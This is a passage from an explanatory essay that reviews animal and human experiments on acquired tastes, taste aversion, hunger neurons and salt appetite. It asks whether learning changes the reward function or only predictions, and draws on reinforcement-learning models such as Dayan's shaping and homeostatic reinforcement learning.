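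Bitter drinks often contain a drug. In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) describe two ways in which coffee could become more acceptable. A drinker may get used to the bitterness and notice it less, which would be an input change, or may come to associate the taste with the effects of caffeine. They count coffee as a true acquired taste only for drinkers who enjoy it for itself and would happily drink good decaffeinated coffee with nobody watching. They also imagine a magic button that delivers the caffeine without the drink. Anyone who would press it and skip the coffee is using coffee as a new way to get something they already wanted.

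These tests identify people who drink coffee for its effects, but they do not distinguish a changed reward from a stored prediction of reward. After a thousand cups followed by caffeine, the value function will assign a high value to the taste itself, so decaffeinated coffee would still attract the drinker even if its taste brought no reward. A better test would be to replace all of the person's coffee with decaffeinated coffee for several months and see whether the enjoyment lasted.

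### A weaker burn or an enjoyable one

Chilli eaters might feel less burn, which would be a change in sensory input that starts in the mouth. Capsaicin first irritates nerve endings and then makes them less responsive. After a rest of a few minutes, a second dose can feel milder than the first, and the effect can last up to a day. Someone who eats chilli at every meal may therefore never feel the full burn. Uçuk and Spence (2026), in *Spicy Personality*, give this desensitisation as a reason repeated exposure makes people more accepting of spicy food.

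Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. In one experiment that Siebert and colleagues review, people who ate chilli rated the burn of capsaicin 5.8 on average, while people who did not eat it rated the burn 15.0. But two other studies found no relation between how much chilli people ate and how strong a burn they reported, and in a fourth, regular chilli eaters rated the burn as stronger. Differences in timing could explain some of this conflict, because doses of capsaicin given in quick succession feel hotter instead of milder.

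Even a large loss of sensation would not explain why people prefer food that burns. If chilli eaters only felt the burn less, they should still like a dish best without chilli. Rozin and colleagues gave 40 Americans crackers with different amounts of chilli and found that some burn improved the flavour in the first minute. Only a weak burn did so for people who liked chilli slightly, and the more a person liked chilli, the stronger the burn that improved the cracker. Rozin and Schiller conclude that chilli eaters come to like "the same burning sensation" that puts other people and animals off.

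They suggest several reasons why people come to like the burn. Chilli may improve bland food, have good effects after the meal or win approval, and people could learn to like the burn by associating it with any of these. Their most distinctive suggestion is that the burn has to be unpleasant at first. In their view, people enjoy the contrast between the body's reaction, with sweat and watering eyes as if something were wrong, and the knowledge that nothing is. Rozin later called this benign masochism and compared it to riding a roller coaster or crying at a sad film. Consistent with this, many chilli eaters in the 1980 study most liked a burn just below the level they found unpleasant.

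If this account is correct, people could come to enjoy chilli without any mapping change. The reward function might always have given a positive value to alarm in a situation known to be safe, but a small child eating chilli for the first time has never been in that situation. As experience changes what the child expects from the burn, the encoder starts to represent it as safe, and the reward function responds to the new representation as it always would have. The same burn would still feel as bad as it first did if the child believed their mouth was injured.

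One objection is that adults who hate chilli also know it is harmless. If knowing this were enough to make people like chilli, a short explanation should convert them. A defender of the account could reply that knowing a fact is different from having learned it by experience, just as placebo relief can outlast a person's belief in the treatment. That would explain why the taste takes years of exposure to acquire, but it also makes the account hard to distinguish from one in which exposure slowly changes the reward function.

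Animals provide some evidence about how much thought it takes to come to like chilli. Nearly everyone over five or six in the Mexican village liked it, but the village animals, which ate it daily in leftovers, showed no preference for it. This suggests that exposure and a full stomach are not enough. Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) describes a test by Rozin and Keith Kennel in which two captive chimpanzees acquired a preference for spicy crackers. A taste for chilli therefore does not require a human culture's ideas about bravery or cuisine, although these chimpanzees lived closely with people.

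### Scanning people who like and dislike hot sauce

Brain scans might show where people who enjoy the burn of chilli start to differ from people who hate it. Luo, Lohrenz and colleagues (2024), in *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses*, squirted hot sauce, mild sauce or water into the mouths of 47 people in a scanner. The hot sauce contained about three and a half times as much capsaicin as the mild one. Participants continuously rated how hot their mouth felt and how much they liked the flavour. The researchers classed 24 people as likers, because their two ratings tended to rise together, and 22 as dislikers, because their liking fell as the heat rose. They left out one person whose ratings showed neither pattern.

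A picture of two chilli peppers appeared six seconds before each squirt. In the first run the peppers were always grey. In the second, two red peppers meant hot sauce, one red and one blue meant mild sauce, and two blue meant water. Both groups could then expect the same burn, but presumably one would look forward to it and the other would dread it.

With the coloured peppers, likers rated the mild sauce as less hot than before. Their heat ratings for the hot sauce and their liking for any of the squirts did not reliably change. Activity during the sauces rose in the anterior insula and in two frontal regions that earlier studies have linked to placebo relief. The cues showed no effect on the NPS, the brain pattern that tracks nociceptive input. Dislikers rated the sauces just as hot as before but liked both about a third of a standard deviation less. Their NPS scores were higher for the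 sauces than for water only when the peppers were coloured. Within the NPS, this change appeared in the insula, which is involved in negative emotion, but not in the thalamus or the primary touch cortex.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the cues affected the two groups' ratings differently and found no significant difference for heat (p = 0.66) or liking (p = 0.19). They caution against treating the separate results for each group as a difference between the groups, so the study does not establish that liking a burn determines how the brain uses a warning about it. The grey peppers also always came first, so the two runs differed in how much chilli people had already eaten as well as in the cues.

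The study also cannot show whether likers feel a weaker burn. The two groups' heat ratings were almost identical with the grey peppers, but the researchers had first rescaled each person's ratings to have the same average and spread, so someone who felt half as much burn throughout would have had the same scores. The study could not show what had changed when the likers acquired the taste, because it compared people who already liked or disliked chilli. Researchers would have to scan the same people before and after months of eating chilli to find out.

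### When a sweet taste becomes disgusting

Learning to dislike a taste is faster and easier to study than learning to like one. In conditioned taste aversion, an animal that falls ill after eating something later rejects its taste, even if the food did not cause the illness. A single illness can be enough. Experimenters usually let a rat drink something sweet and then give it lithium chloride, which makes it sick.

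A rat that stops drinking a flavoured liquid might find the taste disgusting, or might like it as much as before but avoid it because of the consequences. Schier, Hyde and Spector (2019), in *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, illustrate the difference with two people who eat shrimp for the first time. One gets food poisoning and the other gets hives. Both avoid shrimp afterwards, but only the person who had food poisoning starts to find it disgusting.

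They counted facial reactions such as gaping to separate the two in rats. Rats share many of these reactions with mice, horses, apes and human infants, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*. Schier and colleagues let rats drink saccharin, a sweetener with no calories, and infused a substance straight into the gut. Some rats received lithium chloride in one of several doses, some received lactose, which adult rats digest badly, and a control group received ordinary salt water. Later the experimenters ran saccharin into each rat's mouth through a tube, so that every rat tasted the same amount whether it wanted to or not.

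Rats given lactose, a moderate dose of lithium or a high dose of lithium all avoided saccharin when they had a choice, but only the high dose made them gape at it. In a separate test, rats had to lick an empty spout more and more times for each small taste of saccharin. The high dose made them give up sooner, but lactose did not. Avoiding a taste and finding it disgusting are therefore different results of learning, and how much an animal drinks is a poor measure of how much it likes the drink. These results are also good evidence that gaping measures something other than a decision to avoid a food, although they cannot show what, if anything, the rat feels.

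Rats that have learned to avoid sugar still seem to taste how sweet it is. In *Behavioral Disassociation of Perceived Sweet Taste Intensity and Hedonically Positive Palatability*, Fonseca, Sandoval-Herrera and colleagues (2020) trained nine rats to go to one side after a drop of 3% sugar solution and to the other after a drop of 18%, rewarding correct choices with water. The rats needed about 19 sessions to learn this. Five of them were then given lithium twice after drinking the stronger solution, while the other four were given salt water. The five learned to avoid sugar but still sorted the drops about as accurately as before, including drops of intermediate strength that they had never been rewarded for sorting.

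Fonseca and colleagues judged the rats' dislike by how much they drank, a measure Schier and colleagues had shown to be ambiguous. But each injection contained 1.5 millimoles of lithium per kilogram of body weight (7.5 ml/kg of a 0.2 molar solution), the same dose that made the other rats gape, so sugar probably disgusted these rats too.

Together, the two experiments come closer to showing a mapping change than anything in the placebo research. The animals tasted the same sweetener and could still tell strong from weak, and the change appeared within seconds in a nonverbal response, days after the illness had passed. One condition remains unmet, because the rat has good reason to expect sickness to follow. The taste might also bring back some of the nausea. In that case, the reward function would be responding to nausea as it always had, and learning would have changed the rat's state rather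 than the mapping.

### Flavours paired with nutrients

Good consequences also change what animals eat. In flavour–nutrient conditioning, an animal learns to prefer a flavour that has come before nourishment. In ordinary meals, the taste and the nutrients arrive together, so researchers cannot tell which is responsible for the preference. To separate the two, they give a rat flavoured water with no calories and pump nutrients directly into its stomach as it drinks. Garvin Holman seems to have been the first to report the effect, in 1968, according to Sclafani (2016) in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*.

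In *Learning of food preferences*, Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues (2021) report that stomach infusions can turn an innate aversion to a bitter or sour taste into a strong preference, and that such preferences resist fading after the infusions stop. But they change when the consequences are reversed. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, mice learned to prefer a flavour that came with glucose over one that came with a similar molecule that the body cannot use for energy. Six sessions after the experimenters swapped the flavours, the mice's preference for the one that now came with glucose had risen from 8% to 78%.

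A rat that strongly prefers a bitter drink may still find the bitterness unpleasant and drink it for its effects, as a patient takes medicine. Some evidence does suggest that the response to a taste can itself change. In *The Role of Post-Ingestive Feedback in the Development of an Enhanced Appetite*, rats tasted glucose or fructose while one of the two sugars went into their stomachs. In later trials too brief for digestion to matter, rats that had received the same sugar they tasted licked more for glucose than for fructose. Rats that had received the other sugar licked slightly more for fructose, the taste that had been paired with glucose in the gut. Sugar in the gut had changed the rats' immediate response to taste, but eager licking can reflect wanting as well as liking.

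Researchers can ask people how pleasant they find a flavour. In *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, 52 volunteers drank two flavours of low-fat yoghurt drink at home, each on two days. One flavour contained maltodextrin, a carbohydrate that added about 100 calories to a 150-gram serving, and the other contained a thickener with almost no calories. The volunteers drank more of the higher-calorie flavour but did not rate it as more pleasant. Four days is a short time to acquire a taste, and the study could have missed a small change in pleasure. This kind of learning is also hard to detect in people because their eating histories differ so much. Virginia Tech's *Gut check* (2025) describes how researchers tried to reduce this problem by using ten unfamiliar flavours.

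### Dayan's proposal that liking is a first estimate

If food's effects in the gut determine what animals eventually choose, it is unclear why food should taste pleasant at all. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, answers that digestion is too slow. By the time it ends, the animal has done many other things that might have caused the benefit. Taste and smell allow a quick prediction of the food's effects in the gut. On this view, liking is that prediction, and later information can correct it.

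Dayan's model adds one term to the temporal-difference error. In the notation used earlier, with s for the whole situation (z and h together) and no discounting,

δ = r′ + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s).

The reward r′ is the nutritional benefit that the gut detects. The function φ gives each situation a provisional score, which is high while a sweet taste predicts nourishment. The pleasure of the first mouthful corresponds to the jump in φ, the term in square brackets. Engineers call this method potential-based shaping, where "shaping" means giving a learner extra rewards along the way. The potential, φ, is like height in a landscape, because the climbs and descents cancel out on any walk that returns to its starting point.

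Dayan simulated three foods. The first is nutritious but not sweet (φ = 0, r = 2), the second is sweet but has no nutritional value (φ = 2, r = 0), and the third is moderately sweet and moderately nutritious (φ = 1, r = 1). A shortened version of the calculation uses three moments: before eating, tasting and digestion. The score φ is zero before eating and after digestion, and V starts at zero everywhere. After each error, the agent adds 0.4 times the error to V, as in Dayan's simulation.

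When the agent first tastes the sweet, empty food, φ jumps from 0 to 2, so the error is +2 and the value of the moment before eating rises to 0.8. At digestion no nutrients arrive and φ drops back to 0, so the error is −2 and the value of the tasting moment falls to −0.8. At the second meal φ again jumps by 2, but the agent moves from a moment with a value of 0.8 to one with a value of −0.8. The error is 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the value before eating rises to 0.96. By the third meal the value of the tasting moment has fallen to −1.28. The error is 2 − 1.28 − 0.96 = −0.24, and the food begins to lose its appeal.

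| Meals eaten | Nutritious, not sweet (0, 2) | Sweet, empty (2, 0) | Matched (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Eventually | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each number is the learned value of the moment before eating, which determines how strongly the food attracts the agent. The sweet, empty food is at first the most attractive of the three, but its value eventually falls to zero.

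Shaping speeds up learning because it produces an error at the first taste. Without shaping, learned value spreads back by only one moment per meal. For the food that is not sweet, the value before eating does not rise until the second meal, and if ten moments separated the taste from the benefit, it would not rise until the eleventh. With a correct φ, it starts to rise at the first meal, however long digestion takes.

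The final values are correct because the shaping terms sum to (φ − 0) + (0 − φ) = 0 over a whole meal, so the total is always r. In the model, the value of the tasting moment settles at r − φ, which is −2 for the sweet, empty food. The taste stays as pleasant as before, but the learned expectation of disappointment exactly offsets that pleasure. Dayan compares liking to a loan and wanting to its repayment.

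If sweetness were an ordinary extra reward, nothing would later cancel it. The three foods would be worth 0 + 2, 2 + 0 and 1 + 1, each totalling 2, so an agent would have no reason to prefer any of them to pure sweetener. Engineers have met the same problem. In an example Dayan mentions, an agent riding a simulated bicycle received a bonus for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles.

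A real taste system could not keep φ at exactly the right level throughout digestion. When Dayan let φ decline steadily after the taste, the value before eating rose quickly, dipped for a while and then recovered to the correct level. Matching each taste to its effects is harder. When experimenters give animals nutritious and empty pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often credit the wrong one for the effects.

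### Does a change in pleasure show a change in reward?

If Dayan is right, the pleasure of a taste comes from φ, a first estimate, while the reward function's output, r, comes from the body's later assessment. A rat that gapes at saccharin after an illness has a lower φ for saccharin, and a person who has come to love chilli may have a higher φ for the burn. Either change could occur while r stayed the same. So even an experiment that held the signal, the body and every expectation constant would show only that φ had changed.

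Dayan kept φ fixed in the simulations but accepts that learning can alter it, with taste aversion as the main example. Final values are still correct as long as φ eventually stops changing and the animal keeps sampling the food. Suppose the matched food, with a learned value of 1, becomes disgusting after an unrelated illness, so that φ falls from 1 to −1 while r remains 1. The value before eating drops to 0.2 at the next meal and 0.04 at the one after. It then climbs slowly back towards 1, but only if the animal keeps eating the food despite its disgust. Most animals would stop eating it and so would never discover that it was harmless.

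The strongest support for the proposal is that choice can change without a matching change in pleasure, roughly as the proposal requires. The yoghurt drinkers consumed more of the nourishing flavour without liking it more. Dayan notes that the change in pleasure is small compared with the change in wanting, although researchers once expected nutrients to work entirely by making a flavour more pleasant. Evidence on dopamine, which many neuroscientists think carries the error δ, also fits the proposal. The sweetener sucralose, which has no nutritional value, triggers as much dopamine release as sugar does in one part of the striatum, a region involved in reward, as expected if a sweet taste produces an error by itself.

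These findings would also be expected if taste and nutrition were two separate rewards. To distinguish the theories, experimenters would have to test whether a sweet food with no calories stays attractive after long experience. Its attraction should fade to nothing if shaping is correct, but last indefinitely if sweetness is a separate reward. Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared the three foods. The fact that some people drink diet cola for years is some evidence against shaping, but it isn't decisive, because most of them also eat sugar, so sweetness in general still predicts energy.

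Chilli raises a different difficulty, because people come to crave it and not just tolerate it. Suppose the burn starts with a φ of −2, as a warning of injury, and the injury never comes. Learning would cancel the false warning and raise the value before eating to 0, leaving the person indifferent to chilli. To explain the craving, the theory must include some further reward, such as better-tasting food, approval or the thrill of a safe threat. If the burn becomes pleasant in its own right, as Rozin and Schiller maintain, φ itself must also change. Dayan's model allows such a change but does not specify when it should happen.

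Dayan also considers a more radical version with no external reward, in which r is always 0 and evolution has supplied a second φ that scores the body's internal condition. Shaping that does not distort an agent's values also cannot create them, so this version works only if the body is in a different condition after a meal than before it. The improvement in its condition would then replace r as the reward.

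Whether acquired tastes refute the immutable reward assumption therefore depends on what "reward" means. LeCun puts pleasure and pain inside the intrinsic cost module, and on that definition the reward includes the shaping term as well as r. A rat that learns to gape at sugar is then a good candidate for a mapping change, subject to the doubts about nausea and expectation. Such a change would also be less alarming than LeCun suggests, because learning can revise φ without altering what the agent ultimately values. If the reward is only r, none of the taste experiments described here shows that it changed.

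## Learned control of hunger and salt appetite

A slice of bread is delicious after a day without food and unappealing after a large lunch. An unchanging reward function can produce both responses because the body's internal state is one of its inputs, so hunger alone does not contradict the immutable reward assumption. But animals also learn about food and hunger, and this learning might change the need signal, the rule that turns need and food into reward, or only what the animal predicts.

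### How the body signals hunger

Much of the research on hunger concerns a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps keep conditions in the body steady. They are called AgRP neurons after agouti-related peptide, a signalling molecule they release. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which excites these neurons. Leptin from body fat and insulin from the pancreas inhibit them. According to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, a hungry animal has more ghrelin and less leptin and insulin, which makes AgRP neurons more active.

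*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that activating AgRP neurons makes mice seek food and eat intensely, while silencing them makes mice stop eating or even starve. Activating them also makes a well-fed mouse perform a sequence of actions that had earned it food only when it was hungry. AgRP activity is therefore a natural candidate for the part of the internal state, h, that represents energy need.

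The effect of need on pleasure is called alliesthesia and is not limited to food. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of water during thirst, warmth in the cold, and the taste of seawater when the body is short of sodium.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this dependence on need into an exact rule. They describe the body by a list of quantities, H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as blood glucose, temperature and water balance. Each has a set point, h*, which is its ideal level. Drive is the distance between the body's present condition and the set points:

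D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m).

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. If a meal changes the body by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose energy is the only need and a meal supplies 4 units of it. If n is 4 and m is 2, drive is the square of the energy deficit.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
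|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 below the set point | 6 below | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 6 below | 2 below | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 below | at the set point | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 below | 2 above | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| at the set point | 4 above | 0 | 16 | −16 |

Under this single rule, the reward for the same meal ranges from −16 to 64. Keramati and Gutkin require n to be larger than m because otherwise hunger would not make food more rewarding. If n and m were equal, drive would equal the deficit, and the meal's reward would be 4 at every deficit of 4 or more.

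They also require m to be larger than 1, so one need reduces the reward for meeting another. If the agent in the top row is also 10 units short of water, eating the same food at the same level of hunger lowers its drive from about 141 to 106, and the reward is 35 instead of 64.

An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body close to the set points, as long as it discounts later rewards. If the discount is γ and D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at successive moments, the discounted rewards add up to

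D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change the first drive, D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, the total would be D₀ minus the last drive, and an agent could starve for a week and eat its fill on the last day without reducing its total.

Keramati and Gutkin, like Dayan, propose that the brain uses an early estimate of K, based on taste and smell, in place of K itself in the reward formula. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach, although both routes quenched their thirst equally well.

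The estimate also creates a weakness. Suppose a sweetener with no calories tastes just like the meal in the table. An agent with a deficit of 10 earns 64 from the first serving, remains 10 units short, and earns another 64 from the next. The guarantee of a stable body fails even though the reward function is fixed and works as designed. Should the agent learn that the sweetener is empty, its estimate would fall to zero and so would the reward. That is an input change, since the estimate is part of the description z. (In Dayan's model, by contrast, the sweetener stays pleasant and later disappointment cancels its value.)

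### Hunger neurons that respond before the first bite

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, found that AgRP neurons in hungry mice become less active when food appears, before the mice eat. They had expected the activity to fall slowly as a meal was digested, as it should if the neurons measured only the body's energy. They recorded the neurons in moving mice, using a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active and an optical fibre to measure the light. When they put a pellet of ordinary chow in front of mice that had fasted overnight, the signal fell by about 37%, mostly in the first 20 seconds or so. On average, 96% of the change came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect.

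The method adds up the light from the whole group of neurons, so it cannot show how many fell silent, though not all of them did. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* supports the main finding with a different technique. Electrode recordings from single neurons, probably including AgRP neurons, showed slow changes over the day and faster changes within minutes or seconds of food and food cues.

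The size of the drop depended on the food and on how hungry the mouse was. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54% in fasted mice and by 24% in mice that had eaten freely, which did not respond to chow. Access to the food also mattered, though peanut butter in a container that let the mice see and smell it still produced a large drop. When Chen and colleagues hid the peanut butter under the cage, so that the mice could only smell it, the signal fell by 12% and returned to its starting level within eight minutes.

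Taking chow away after two minutes also reversed the drop, but the recovery was much slower than the fall, with a time constant of 258 seconds instead of 15. Other recordings over several days suggest that the neurons respond to the loss of food as well as to its arrival. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* reports that AgRP activity rises rapidly when experimenters remove a mouse's food at the start of a fast, whereas the traditional explanation for the rise during fasting is a gradual loss of energy stores.

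Chen and colleagues concluded that the response to chow needs no training because it appeared in each mouse's first trial. But the mice had eaten chow before the experiment, so they could already have learned its look and smell. Chocolate is a better test because it was new to them. They responded to it the first time, and by the fourth test the response was more than twice as fast. Learning therefore seems to affect the speed of the response, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the response is innate.

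These recordings make it harder to identify AgRP activity with h. If the reward function used the neurons' moment-to-moment activity as its measure of need, the sight of food would lower that measure, and the food would become less rewarding just as the mouse started to eat. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that as little as one minute of AgRP stimulation, before mice had food, made them eat more afterwards. The effect grew with longer stimulation, and after 30 to 60 minutes the mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. The neurons appear to release neuropeptide Y, a chemical signal that continues to promote eating after their own activity has dropped. That slower signal is a better candidate for the reward function's measure of need.

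Chen and colleagues suggest that the fast drop stops a mouse from searching once it has found food. If the mouse then fails to eat, hunger returns, which may teach it to eat what it finds. According to *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, the drop lasts for tens of minutes only if signals from the gut confirm the meal. On this account, the drop works like a forecast of relief that holds only if the mouse eats, much like the provisional score in Dayan's model. Neurons that scientists long thought measured the body's energy would then be changing their activity based on a prediction.

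### When expectation changes the body

Learning can also alter the body itself. Keramati and Gutkin cite insulin release before a meal as one of several responses that prepare the body for a coming change. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so an animal that learns to release it at the usual mealtime has changed one of the quantities in H.

Their clearest example involves body temperature. Experimenters gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The animals' temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. This learned change in body state can be measured with a thermometer, and it does not require any change in how bad it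 feels to be cold.

In *Mind Over Milkshakes*, Crum, Corbin and colleagues (2011) tested whether a belief about food could have a similar effect on ghrelin. They analysed data from 46 people who each drank two milkshakes, a week apart, after fasting overnight. Both shakes contained 380 calories, but one was labelled as an "indulgent" 620-calorie shake and the other as a "sensible" 140-calorie one. The researchers took blood before participants saw the label, after they studied it, and after they drank the shake.

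Ghrelin fell more steeply after the "indulgent" shake and stayed flat or rose slightly with the "sensible" one. The overall difference in pattern was barely significant (p = 0.04) and came mainly from the period after drinking (p = 0.02). The labels had no clear effect before drinking (p = 0.34). These are modest results from one small experiment, and no published replication is easy to find.

The labels did not affect how hungry people said they were. Tomiyama and Mann (2011), in *Commentary on Crum, Corbin, Brownell, and Salovey (2011)*, found this puzzling because ghrelin is supposed to drive hunger, and they were also surprised that the labels did not affect taste ratings or enjoyment. Crum and colleagues point out that participants rated their hunger ten minutes before each blood sample, so the ratings may have missed a later change. Yet in older experiments that Crum and colleagues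 review, people who believed they had eaten a high-calorie snack reported feeling fuller and generally ate less afterwards, whatever the snack contained.

If the ghrelin result is correct, what people had learned about rich and light foods changed a hormone that signals need, which would be a state change. But no measure of reward changed, so the study does not show that the label made food more or less rewarding.

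### A disgusting cue that became attractive at once

Salt allows a sharper test than food because a well-nourished laboratory rat has probably never been seriously short of it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with a metal lever that came out of the wall while a sound played. Each time, a tube then squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth, and the rat gaped in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by no squirt. Touching a lever neither produced nor prevented a squirt. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

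After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that remove sodium and mimic the hormonal signals of a shortage. The next day, the salt lever came out but no salt followed. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, most of the rats also made the facial movements that go with a pleasant taste, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

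When Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats the salt solution again, these positive facial reactions were about 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and disgust reactions fell by more than half. Brain recordings show a similar reversal. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty solution lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below normal, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar did.

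An unchanged rule can easily explain the reward of the taste itself. Suppose the solution supplies 4 units of sodium and the table's formula applies to sodium instead of energy. The reward is then −16 for a rat at its set point and 64 for a rat 10 units short of it.

The response to the lever is harder to explain. A value function trained by temporal-difference learning would have stored a negative value for the lever, because only bad things had ever followed it. That value could not rise until the rats experienced the lever followed by good-tasting salt, and they had not. They must have combined their knowledge that salt followed the lever with their present need for salt.

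Robinson and Berridge model this by adding log κ to the cue's learned value, where κ is a number that represents the effect of the current bodily state. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1, so log κ is 0. If the learned value is −2 and a salt shortage raises κ to 20, the natural logarithm of κ is about 3, so the total is about 1 and the cue becomes attractive. The model has to add rather than multiply, because −2 times any positive number is still negative. However, κ has to rise for the salt lever and not for the others, and the equation alone does not explain why. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, this selectivity follows directly, because a sodium shortage increases the reward only of things that supply sodium.

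The result also holds when the cue is a flavour instead of a lever. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier studies in which rats had tasted salt mixed with a bitter or sour flavour. When the rats later became short of sodium, they sought out that flavour even without the salt, before they had tasted salt while short of sodium.

### Rats that kept working for food they did not need

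An experiment Bernard Balleine published in 1992 seems to suggest the opposite. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes how he trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then let some of them eat their fill. In the test, as in outcome devaluation, pressing the lever produced nothing. The sated rats pressed as often as the hungry ones unless they had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry, in which case they pressed less.

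When the lever delivered pellets again, the sated rats stopped pressing it after a few trials (Rigoli, 2026, *On the origin of the reward function*). They seem to have needed to taste the food while full to learn that it was no longer worth working for, a process psychologists call incentive learning. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* replicated Balleine's finding and showed that the effect of tasting the food again depended on how much training the rats had already received.

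Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern with thirst. They trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink and tested half of them after unlimited access to water. In this half, rats that had previously had the drink only when thirsty pressed at 107% of their rate in the last training session, while those that had previously had it when not thirsty pressed at 40%. For rats still thirsty at the test, the figures were 53% and 66%, respectively.

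A further experiment tested whether the rats had simply lost interest in the whole apparatus. In it, 36 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had earlier tasted one of the drinks when thirsty and the other when not. After unlimited water, the rats cut back specifically on the action that had produced the drink they had tasted when not thirsty, so they must have remembered which action produced which drink.

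These rats' value function V(z, h) had never been trained on this food with h in the sated condition, so it carried over a high value from the hungry condition. Tasting the food while sated produced a low reward, from which V could then learn. The reward function would have given this low reward even before the tasting, but the rats did not use it when deciding to press the lever. The salt experiment suggests immediate revaluation because the rats' behaviour changed before they had tasted salt in the new state. In Balleine's experiment, behaviour changed only after the rats had tasted the food in the new state, which suggests relearning.

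### Byrnes's attempt to reconcile the two results

Steven Byrnes first explained the salt result in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* by supposing that innate brain circuits can detect when a rat imagines the taste of salt, and reward the thought if the body needs salt. Byrnes later marked the essay as out of date and now offers an account of both experiments.

The revised account distinguishes two kinds of learned prediction. One is a general estimate of how good things are going to be, which is close to the value function. The other is a set of narrow predictions of particular bodily events, such as a salty taste or nausea. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these narrow predictions with information about the body's current state. If one of these circuits treats imminent salt as good when the body is short of salt, a learned cue for salt will become attractive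 as soon as the shortage begins.

Byrnes proposes that the narrow predictions are strong only when the event is close, whereas the general estimate can spread back over many steps. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew, so the rat strongly predicted salt while looking at the lever. Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to the food tray and push open a flap. On this account, their prediction of food at the lever was too weak for the innate circuits to respond to, so they relied on a general estimate formed when they were hungry.

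A detail of Balleine's experiment supports this. Hunger and fullness immediately affected how often the rats opened the flap, even in rats that had not tasted the food in their new state. A sated rat that had not tasted the food while sated might therefore press the lever eagerly but not look for the food. The smell of food near the flap could also explain the effect on flap opening, but later work by Balleine and colleagues confirmed that re-tasting mattered less for actions closer to the food.

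Byrnes also borrows an anecdote from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning Dickinson set out to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he saw the stalls.

The same need for salt can lead to immediate revaluation or to relearning, depending on the test. Robinson and Berridge note that in some experiments, rats deprived of salt for the first time did not pursue actions that used to produce it until they had tasted it again. This counts against the simpler explanation that salt is special, perhaps because a severe shortage can kill. Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference to whether salt has a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive, while Byrnes attributes it mainly to delay. The two explanations overlap because a cue usually comes immediately before its outcome.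 To separate them, an experiment would have to vary the delay while keeping the cue the same.

The salt shortage may also not have been entirely new to the rats. Byrnes concedes that they may have been slightly short of salt at times and eaten slightly salty food. Their value function could then have generalised from those experiences to the far stronger need and taste in the experiment, which would make the lever's sudden appeal an ordinary prediction.

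### Whether learning changes the rule

Most of the learning in these experiments affects predictions. Balleine's rats learned what food was worth to them when they were full, and the salt-deprived rats used an association they had already learned between the lever and salt. The temperature experiment shows that animals can also learn to alter the need signal, and the milkshake study tentatively suggests the same. None of the experiments gives good evidence that learning changed how the brain converts a given need and a given food into reward.

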